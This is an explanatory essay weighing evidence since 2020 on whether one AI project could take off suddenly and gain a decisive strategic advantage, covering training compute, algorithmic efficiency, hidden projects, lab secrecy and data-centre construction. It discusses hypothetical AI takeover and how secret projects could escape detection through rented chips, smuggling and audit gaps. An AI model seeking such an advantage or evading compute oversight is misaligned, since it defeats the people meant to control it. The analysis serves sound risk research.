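# Evidence since 2020 for and against a sudden AI takeover

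## What does the sudden-takeover scenario assume?

The sudden-takeover scenario is the hypothesis that one AI system might improve itself so quickly that it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all others combined, before anyone can react or catch up. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months and has little visible effect beforehand. A slow takeoff lasts years, and weaker systems change the economy first. Evidence about the speed of takeoff does not settle whether a superhuman system could overpower humanity or would try to.

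### The classic versions

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician Irving John Good. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought the step from human to superhuman ability would be short, because engineers who could build a machine with an ordinary mind could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost. But the machine he described was expensive and not secret. He suggested that simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron.

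The small team became part of the scenario later. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a shared blog about whether an AI would "foom", meaning improve its own abilities very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky held that a well-designed mind would need less data and computation than a human brain, so a small group of programmers could teach it. At some point it would become able to improve itself strongly, and a cascade of improvements would bring it close to the limits of its existing hardware. He did not insist on a particular speed. A 2 GHz processor core performs about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^17 in two years, and a two-year rise would still support his argument. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky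 answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but has been done before.

Hanson's main counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s set out to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team introduced the mouse and pioneered hypertext and video conferencing, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he later argued from economic history that growth had sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times in the last few million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and that the gains spread more equally each time. Yudkowsky answered such comparisons by arguing that human inventors have never been able to redesign their own brains,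 whereas an AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the inventing.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the question to a wider public with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, the book calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. A three-year takeoff, which is moderate by Bostrom's definition, now counts as slow.

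### The premises that evidence can reach

Five premises of the classic scenario concern matters on which there has been a good deal of evidence since 2020:

- A single project can get there on modest or hidden resources. High costs count against this, since a project that needs a power station is hard to hide. High costs also thin out the competition, however, so they do not count against every kind of concentrated takeoff.
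- Ability rises abruptly. Somewhere along the way, a small change in design produces a very large change in what the system can do, as a modest difference in brains separates humans from chimpanzees.
- The rise does not wait for new hardware. Chip factories and data centres take far longer than a weekend to build, so a takeoff of days or weeks has to come from better software on machines already running.
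- Rivals cannot copy the advance in time. Hanson listed leaks of information and shared technical standards among the things that keep competitors close together. A product whose quality depends on a few crucial design choices has the opposite effect.
- AI can take over AI research, and the loop feeds itself. It is not enough for AI to help with the work. Hanson pointed out that the loop has to be much stronger than the effects that damp it, such as diminishing returns.

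Some versions of the scenario do not need all of these premises. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends a sudden takeoff without the last one. He thinks a new and far more efficient kind of algorithm could go from seemingly irrelevant to superhuman after perhaps 0–30 person-years of work, even if the AI never improves itself. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from a Washington research centre, describes a version without the small team, in which research speeds up enormously in secret inside a large AI company and outsiders notice little until the resulting systems start to act in the world. Evidence that a small team in a basement could not succeed would therefore not rule out this second version.

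### How developers make a modern model

Good wrote in the 1960s and Yudkowsky in 2008, before the methods behind today's leading systems existed. Those systems are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict each next word or word fragment in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of text, a procedure called gradient descent shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the network predicts.

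Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per parameter per fragment of text, so a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion fragments of training text needs about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. A specialised chip from the mid-2020s might perform 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. This is why frontier models, the most capable of their time, come from a handful of companies, known as frontier labs.

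Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a bug, and an automatic check or another model scores the result. Training then makes the kinds of steps that earned high scores more likely. A task and its scoring rule are together called an environment, and labs want large numbers of them. At a July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, one lab employee said he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments, far more than he could have made alone.

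Labs also keep finding methods that reach the same ability with fewer operations, a gain in algorithmic efficiency. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* combines the two sources of progress in one quantity:

effective compute = compute × quality of the algorithms

A lab that doubles its compute while its methods become three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. If it adds no chips, it still has three times as much, so a takeoff could happen without more hardware. But researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, which also need chips. When the supply of chips limits the pace of research more than the supply of researchers does, the lab faces a compute bottleneck.

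### How soon, how fast and how concentrated

When powerful AI will arrive is a separate question from how fast it will improve afterward and how many actors will control it, though people often treat the three as one. In a passage reproduced on the website organism.earth, Good judged it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that is almost no evidence about whether such a machine would set off an intelligence explosion. Bostrom also separated timing from speed, in a passage quoted in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, where he wrote that superintelligence may take quite a while to arrive and the final stage may still be swift. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if powerful AI comes soon than if it comes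 late. Progress that outpaces forecasts is therefore a reason to expect powerful AI earlier, but not by itself a reason to expect a sudden takeoff.

The slide deck on compute distinguishes how quickly AI's capabilities improve from how quickly its impact on the world grows. A lab could have a superhuman system for months while the economy carried on much as before. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses "discontinuous" only for a switch to a new mode of growth, which would appear as a jump in ability or in its rate of change. Growth along a single smooth curve can therefore be fast without being discontinuous.

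On concentration, Yudkowsky's 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* distinguishes a "local" foom, in one project, from a "global" one across the whole economy. If many companies and countries advanced together, even very fast, none of them would gain a decisive advantage. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thinks a small group or an AI could also take over the world without a step change in anything, though she finds this less likely. Figures on how far rivals trail the leader are therefore evidence about concentration, not about whether AI research accelerates itself. The speed of a takeoff does affect how much a lead matters, since a six-month lead would matter little in a takeoff that lasts five years but might be decisive in one that lasts six weeks.

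### The fast and slow camps

Yudkowsky remains the best-known member of the fast camp. In a written discussion with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he said he expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until a superhuman system ended everything, because technologies often matter only past a threshold. For example, the first nuclear pile was almost critical an hour before it became critical, and earlier nuclear experiments had produced little net power. He argued that weaker AI also has to get past regulators and institutions, so designing a vaccine in an hour rather than a day changes little when the rest of the delay is bureaucratic. Byrnes, who shares much of this outlook, thinks the vast majority of safety researchers now consider the classic scenario somewhere between extraordinarily unlikely and already falsified.

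*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts how Christiano succeeded Hanson as the leading proponent of a slow takeoff. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world. The chimpanzee comparison does not persuade him, because AI developers are selecting for usefulness and evolution was not. He proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would be very unusual by this definition, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate.

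Even in a slow takeoff, the world might not look strange for long before growth becomes very fast. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a case in which AI can substitute perfectly for human labour and its output triples every year. Total output first doubles within one year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, since the total rises from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI produced about 1% of what humans did. Over those four years total output grew by a factor of 1.98, and a little ordinary growth in human output carries it past two, so the takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test. Yet halfway through the four years, AI was still adding only about 11% to human output.

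### How to weigh the evidence

Very few observations are impossible under either view, so what matters is how much more likely one view makes them than the other. Good wrote that any rational inference should combine the initial probability of a hypothesis with what he called "weights of evidence". In terms of odds the rule is short:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if takeoff is fast ÷ its probability if takeoff is slow)

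Suppose a reader gives the fast scenario a 25% chance, which is odds of 1 to 3. An observation three times as likely under the fast scenario as under the slow one changes the odds to 3 to 3, or 50%. An observation three times as likely under the slow scenario changes them to 1 to 9, or 10%. An observation equally likely under both leaves the reader at 25%. Related observations count for less than independent ones. If scores on three tests jump because of one new training method, the jumps are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

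Much of the news about AI is about as likely if the sudden-takeover scenario is right as if it is wrong. Yudkowsky expects even the most sudden system to have forerunners that are recognisable in hindsight, so finding them should hardly change anyone's view. Evidence that their effects were in proportion to their ability would count against him. The growing use of AI inside the labs is similarly ambiguous, because automation that will compound and automation that will soon stall can look alike at the start. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants on each side had ways to account for contrary evidence. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, for instance, one side could see a limit on general intelligence and the other a fault in the software tools that would soon be fixed. Toner and colleagues warn that new data on automation may not be enough to settle the disagreement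 in advance.

Byrnes's version is even harder to test, because he expects superintelligence to come from an undiscovered algorithm that might need no more than a single gaming chip to train. The cost of today's models and how smoothly they improve are only indirect evidence about that. The clearest evidence against him would be today's kind of model reaching superintelligence first, which he believes will never happen.

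## Could a small or hidden project train a superintelligent system?

In Yudkowsky's scenario, a small group of programmers would need a method efficient enough to work on ordinary hardware. The companies behind today's leading systems have instead spent more and more on chips. The argument against a small or hidden project succeeding is that a small team cannot pay for this kind of training, and anyone who can will be hard to overlook.

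### What frontier training costs, and who can see it

At the chip speeds assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 chips 100 days. A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 post *Foom & Doom 1* put the price of 3 × 10^23 operations at roughly $200,000. At that rate, a 10^26 run would cost about $67 million, which is far too much for a hobbyist, but a billionaire or a well-funded start-up could afford it.

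The work around the training run costs much more than the run itself. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A year of spending at that quarter's rate would pay for about 600 runs at $67 million each. Some of the money goes to answering customers' requests, but the company also needs chips for experiments, generating training data and model versions it never releases.

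A project of this size is also conspicuous. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, 29,000 chips need about 40 megawatts, enough to power more than 30,000 American homes. A site like that usually has a substation and rows of cooling equipment, which show up in satellite photographs. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs only about 1.4 megawatts and would fit in an ordinary commercial building. A project could also rent its chips from a cloud company, and satellite photographs of the building would not show who was using them.

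Chip sales are another way to find large projects. The research group Epoch AI tracks where chips end up, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The tracking has gaps. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*. At $30,000 a chip, that would be 100,000 chips, more than three times the number in the 100-day run. Trade data can reveal a flow of that size without showing who received the chips or what they trained. A government could therefore probably hide a large project for a while, but that project would be far bigger than anything a small group could run in a basement.

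### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

The compute needed for a single training run turned out to be a weaker barrier than many people had assumed. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10^26 operations (Radar Digital 2026, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*). He said this was because algorithms had improved very quickly. The 10^26 figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026).

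"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute on the forum, replied in the same thread that the largest models, sold as Fable and Mythos, may well have used more. He assumed 3 × 10^26 operations for one of them, Fable 5.0. He had previously guessed that the smaller Opus models took that many, but lowered his estimate after the disclosure, so even an outsider who followed these models closely had overestimated their compute.

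*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan went further. He thinks a developer that put no limits on its own research might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one run. But he also said compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning consume so much of it. The disclosure therefore shows that a frontier run can use fairly little compute when the company behind it spends tens of billions of dollars a year learning how to do it. Someone who obtained the methods by theft or from a departing employee could skip much of that research, so low-compute runs help imitators more than they help a team that has to discover everything itself.

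The disclosure also affects what governments can see. Laws in California and New York use 10^26 operations to decide which models count as frontier models with extra obligations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this threshold can miss capable models, and that the company has recommended 10^25 since June. A cluster of 1,000 chips could reach 10^25 operations in about 290 days. McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, even other large labs lack some of its methods, and a small outsider is likely to lack more.

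### What a thousand chips could do

How soon a small project could match today's most capable models depends on how fast algorithms improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from many standard tests into one scale to compare models that had not been evaluated on the same test. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year.

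Suppose a project has 1,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations would take:

10^26 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or about eight years

After one year of sixfold gains, the same result would take about 480 days, and after two years about 80. On paper, a project that is hopeless today could by then train a model as good as one from the 2026 frontier in an inconspicuous building.

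The 80 days cover one successful training run by people who already know what to do. They exclude failed runs, experiments to find out which methods work, and the collection or generation of training data. The project would also have to know the improved methods, many of which the labs keep secret. It could save some work by starting from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, though these models trail the leading ones. The finished model would match the best of 2026, which is not a superintelligence.

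Meanwhile, if a leading lab's training compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending has, the lab would gain a factor of 36 from better methods and 16 from more chips over two years, for a total of 576 times the effective compute. The small project, with the same 1,000 chips, would gain only the factor of 36. It could do things it couldn't do before, but the lab's lead in effective compute would be 16 times larger.

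The comparison changes if the leading developers stop. Plan A, a proposal for an international slowdown, would have developers publish their algorithmic advances, on the reasoning that governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. backslashN worried that if frontier training needs less compute than the planners thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters would become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier and that a pause could not last as long. Nesov was less alarmed, because the danger depends on how much compute dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods save a factor of three, matching it still takes 10^26. But in a long pause the gap of 16 in the example would not open up, and a hidden project would have a fixed target.

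### Do better algorithms help small projects?

The example also assumes that a new method saves everyone the same proportion of their compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To see where the gains came from, they took a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

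Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. All the improvements together, including the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including other researchers' estimates for changes the experiments did not cover, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

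Scale could explain most of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. They extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for 2023 training budgets, where it implied a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements contributed a factor of 2.6, for a total gain of roughly 3,400-fold. For a run of only 10^16 operations, the total gain over the decade might have been about 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware.

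They conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with large budgets. Small teams may also find it harder to discover good methods, since an idea that works well at a large scale can look unimpressive at a small one. However, the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. The study also covers nothing after 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

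The time the thousand-chip project would need to match a 10^26 run depends heavily on the yearly rate. The table shows that time for each estimate, assuming the estimate held and applied fully to a project of that size.

| Estimate | Gain per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 480 days | 80 days | 13 days |
| Ho and other researchers, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 1,020 days | 360 days | 130 days |
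| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | 2.1-fold | 1,380 days | 660 days | 310 days |

The lowest rate could still be too high, because it describes developers whose budgets were growing at the same time. However, 1,000 modern chips running for a year perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, a thousand times the 2023 budget in the study. A project of that size is small only compared with the frontier labs. The finding counts much more strongly against a team with a few dozen chips, which is closer to what "basement" suggests.

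However, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale, so most of the progress came from a single rare change. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that a few crucial insights matter most, over Hanson's view that progress comes from thousands of small ones. It is also possible that almost anyone could make the next big change.

### A method that works more like the brain

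All these figures are for the kind of network that labs already train. Byrnes expects a different kind of algorithm, mainly because of the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* he describes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and is the main source of human intelligence. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet humans used it, without modification, to invent farming, science and rockets. He infers that there is a compact and very powerful learning algorithm that researchers have not found yet.

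*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that the amount of computation in a human brain is a good upper bound on what the system would need, since that much is enough for the brain. The $200,000 run uses 3 × 10^23 operations, which is one rough estimate of how many a brain performs in a lifetime. The 1,000 chips in the example could do this in about nine days, but a single gaming chip that sustained 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 95 years. Byrnes's guess that one such chip would be enough for training therefore requires either a much lower estimate of the brain's computation or an algorithm that learns with much less computation. The weaker claim that a small company could afford the run doesn't depend on either of these.

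Several people who replied to Byrnes questioned whether the brain has such a secret. One commenter pointed out that newer network designs, such as RWKV and Mamba, match the transformer without substantially exceeding it, which suggests that they all face the same bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another answered that the bottleneck could come from the whole approach, which is roughly what Byrnes believes. A third thought that the cortex and the transformer do much the same thing, and that language models lack the equivalent of the brain's deeper regions. In that case, the missing part would probably be added to an existing model, and the companies with the best models would be best placed to use it.

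Others accept that a better algorithm may exist but doubt that it would arrive suddenly. As Christiano would expect, researchers would probably have an incomplete but already useful version before they had a complete one. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear many years after they first became possible. His counterexamples are wheeled suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The first three are weak precedents, because no industry was spending billions of dollars a year looking for them.

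The timing is also uncertain. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its central algorithm, and one reader saw no compelling reason to expect them to find it in the next five or ten years. The commenter who supplied the $200,000 figure replied that researchers have only recently been able to afford many experiments on the scale of a human lifetime. But he thought such considerations alone should not put the chance of human-level AI within ten years above about 25%.

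*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* disputes a related assumption, that the brain is so inefficient that an AI could easily beat it for the same money. Byrnes does not need this assumption to argue that human-level AI could be cheap, because matching the brain would be enough. He does need something like it to argue that a system on modest hardware could become vastly superhuman before anyone with more chips adopts the same algorithm. Large labs, which have far more hardware, might adopt it quickly, since he also expects much of the progress to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their work. A small team would have to keep the decisive step secret, or get from there to superintelligence before the labs noticed.

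The costs of today's models are only indirect evidence against such an algorithm, but no evidence since 2020 makes it more likely. Readers who gave Byrnes's scenario a 5% chance in 2020 have little reason to change that estimate much based on these figures.

### Secrecy inside a known lab

The evidence suggests that a small outsider using the methods known today is much less likely to train a superintelligent system. Such a team would need chips for experiments as well as for the final run, and methods that better-funded competitors are trying to keep secret. By the time it could afford to train last year's frontier model, the leaders would have a better one. Anthropic's disclosure weakens this conclusion but doesn't reverse it, since many more organisations can afford a run that costs tens of millions of dollars than one that costs billions.

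A large lab does not have these problems, because it already owns or rents the chips and is expected to use a lot of electricity. Satellite photographs can show how large a data centre is, but not whether its chips are running existing models for customers or training a new system. In late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had models stronger than any they had released. Toner and colleagues describe a version of the scenario in which research speeds up in secret inside a large company, and that version requires only this kind of concealment.

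Even outsiders with good access can publish only part of what they learn. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is an ordinary commercial motive, but the redactions hide the kind of evidence that would reveal a rapid acceleration.

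Better records could narrow the gap. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every company log the chip-hours and purpose of all its computing work and publish a summary. They think basic logging would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. For a company that spends $40 billion a year on compute, 6% is $2.4 billion, enough for about 35 training runs of 10^26 operations at the price above. As runs get cheaper, it will be harder to rule out a secret one, even with a good audit.

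## How quickly can a leading lab add chips, power and data centres?

A large lab can hide what its chips are doing more easily than it can get more chips, which depend on factories, power plants and buildings that take years to finish. These delays support the common argument for a slow takeoff, that AI cannot advance faster than its hardware, only if the lab needs new hardware to make rapid progress.

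### From a chip order to a running data centre

A new chip plant can take years to reach volume production. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Advanced packaging then joins the processors to stacks of high-bandwidth memory so that data reaches them fast enough. Packaging and memory are both scarce, and Intel said in autumn 2026 that shortages of these and other components had limited its shipments (EconoTimes, *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits*, 2026). Finished chips start work fairly soon after they are sold. Cottier and Bye (2026) assume a gap of four months in their study of a Chinese site, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*.

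The building usually takes longer. Epoch AI tracks large American sites using satellite photographs, permits and company statements. It found that they needed between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, about 25 times the power of the 29,000-chip cluster described earlier. That period starts when workers clear the land or begin to build, so it leaves out much of the time spent finding a site and getting permits. When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and the first operation, to fit out the interior and install racks and network cables.

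Power equipment has the longest waits. Clean Power Press, a little-known trade site, gives 24 to 36 months for large transformers and 48 to 60 months for large gas turbines, which took 18 to 24 months before 2022. Manufacturers describe similar waits. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), a Mitsubishi Power executive spoke of five-year delivery times and full order books through 2030. Siemens Energy told S&P Global that it had no free capacity until fiscal 2028. GE Vernova's backlog rose from 100 gigawatts after the first quarter of 2026, as Industrial Info reported, to 116 gigawatts in July. Arkolith's *GE Vernova's 116 GW Backlog Tests AI Power Demand* puts output at about 20 gigawatts a year, so the backlog equals nearly six years of production at the current rate. Utilities and other industries have placed many of these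 orders.

Relying on the public grid also involves a long wait. A typical solar, wind or battery project takes about five years, including permits and connection studies, and a transmission line takes about a decade, according to Neon Vagabond's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*.

Most of these waits overlap, because a developer can order turbines, transformers and chips while builders are still clearing the land. The total delay is therefore closer to the longest wait than to the sum. For a company starting from nothing in late 2026 and wanting its own large gas plant, the longest wait would probably be for the turbine, which might arrive in 2031. Some developers avoid this wait by generating power with the cores of old airliner engines mounted on trailers, but Tom's Hardware reports that these are running short too, with many new orders getting delivery dates between 2028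 and 2030.

A leading lab may be limited by something other than power, because its suppliers reserved sites and power years ago. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of the chip analyst Dylan Patel's views, says that the United States can add about 20 gigawatts a year from small gas plants, restarted reactors and grid upgrades, and that memory and processors will limit AI instead. Microsoft's recent results suggest another limit, which is late delivery of computing capacity by outside suppliers. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that the company cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because of these delays. So power is the most likely limit for a newcomer, but no single limit applies to all the leading companies.

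### How fast the largest sites have grown

The fastest well-known case is Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. By xAI's account, reproduced by the investment firm BOND, the company finished it in 122 days after being told it would take 24 months. But xAI used a former Electrolux factory, so the walls and roof were already there. Colossus 2 is a better guide to what a well-funded company can do with a new site. xAI projected that it would take 12 months to build. In Epoch AI's data, Colossus 2 went from no working chips at the end of February 2025 to the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips about 16 months later, in July 2026. It had the equivalent of 280,000 in October 2025.

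An H100-equivalent is the computing performance of one H100, a standard chip of the early 2020s. The table lists some records from the same data, including one site still under construction.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
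| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 (xAI) | 1,100,000 |
| January 2028, planned | Hyperion (Meta) | 3,700,000 |

The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. The record for power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so computing per watt at the largest sites has grown roughly 1.4-fold a year. These figures are estimates, and Epoch AI often infers a building's power from the cooling equipment on its roof. The true cooling capacity could be half or twice the estimate, although the estimates were very close in the two cases Epoch AI could check.

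More ordinary projects have also become faster. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), by the satellite monitoring company SynMax, examined 138 American projects due to open in 2025 and reports that the median build was five months shorter than older planning models assume. Large campuses went up as quickly as small ones. Meta installed chips in fabric tents before the permanent buildings were ready. At one site, workers cleared the land in late April 2025 and put up the first structures by 22 June. SynMax left the tents out of its median because they are unusual and riskier to operate.

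The median covers only projects that break ground, and many never do. Developers announced nearly 600 projects for 2026, totalling more than 30 gigawatts, but SynMax expected only about 200 projects and 10 gigawatts. A lab's announced plans are a poor guide to how much computing power it will have.

### The gap between the United States and China

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye estimated its capacity in November 2026. They used the number and size of its cooling units to work out how much power four buildings could use, then assumed the buildings were filled with the chips Huawei was selling at the time. Three buildings appeared to be running, and by this estimate they held about 105,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones.

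That amounts to 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3% to 13%. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it, and Epoch AI's data give 130,000 H100-equivalents for an Alibaba site at Zhangbei, still only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

China trails the United States by much more in chips than in data centres, so a lack of buildings or electricity does not explain the size of its gap in computing power. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, a little over twice as much. They also report that Chinese builders can complete 100 megawatts in 12 months. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce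 about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is slower. Huawei's main constraint for now is memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows.

These figures are evidence more about concentration than about speed. If an American lab began to pull ahead in 2027, a Chinese competitor could not quickly build a site like Colossus 2 with domestic chips. It could still combine several smaller sites or rent capacity abroad, and how far behind it would be also depends on factors other than computing power.

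### Money and local opposition

Capital spending by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest fleets of data centres, is catching up with the cash their operations bring in. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending at five of them (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) was growing by about 70% a year, while their cash from operations was growing by 23%. If those trends continued, capital spending would equal operating cash around the third quarter of 2026.

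Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion in that quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. According to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), capital spending left Amazon short of cash by about $33.5 billion, Alphabet by $9.1 billion and Meta by $2.1 billion, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. Together the four were about $26 billion short. Alphabet and Meta ran short earlier than their own trends implied. Alphabet had also paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up stocks of its own AI chips for sale, but it would have been short even without the fine.

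Investors have reacted to the cash shortfalls. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% in a day, and Meta's dropped after earnings that looked strong at first glance, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026). But a company that is short of cash can keep building as long as it can borrow or sell shares. Alphabet had already raised $85 billion from shareholders, The Decoder reports, and the ratings agency S&P expected the largest spenders to stay short of cash through 2027 and recover by about 2029.

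Labs with much smaller revenues can borrow too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. It traces nearly $50 billion of debt that finances chips and buildings for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the plan. Investors lend to separate companies that own the equipment, and Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. Google and the chip designer Broadcom promise to cover part of the losses if the payments stop. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% for most of the guaranteed debt. Finance could still become a limit later, because lenders are counting on enormous growth and a bad year could make the next data centres hard to finance. Anthropic's November 2026 securities filing disclosed about $895 billion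 in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is about 22 years of compute spending at the third-quarter rate that Josh You reported.

Local politics can also block a site. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centres, and residents have opposed a site in Michigan, according to *OpenAI Stargate*, Epoch AI's review of the seven US sites in OpenAI's $500 billion building programme. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures counted by CNBC, Political Wire reported. Developers can move elsewhere, but they lose time, especially if they have already secured a power connection. These votes mostly affect unbuilt sites, so companies already running large fleets of chips keep them, while newcomers find it harder to catch up.

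### Does slow construction mean a slow takeoff?

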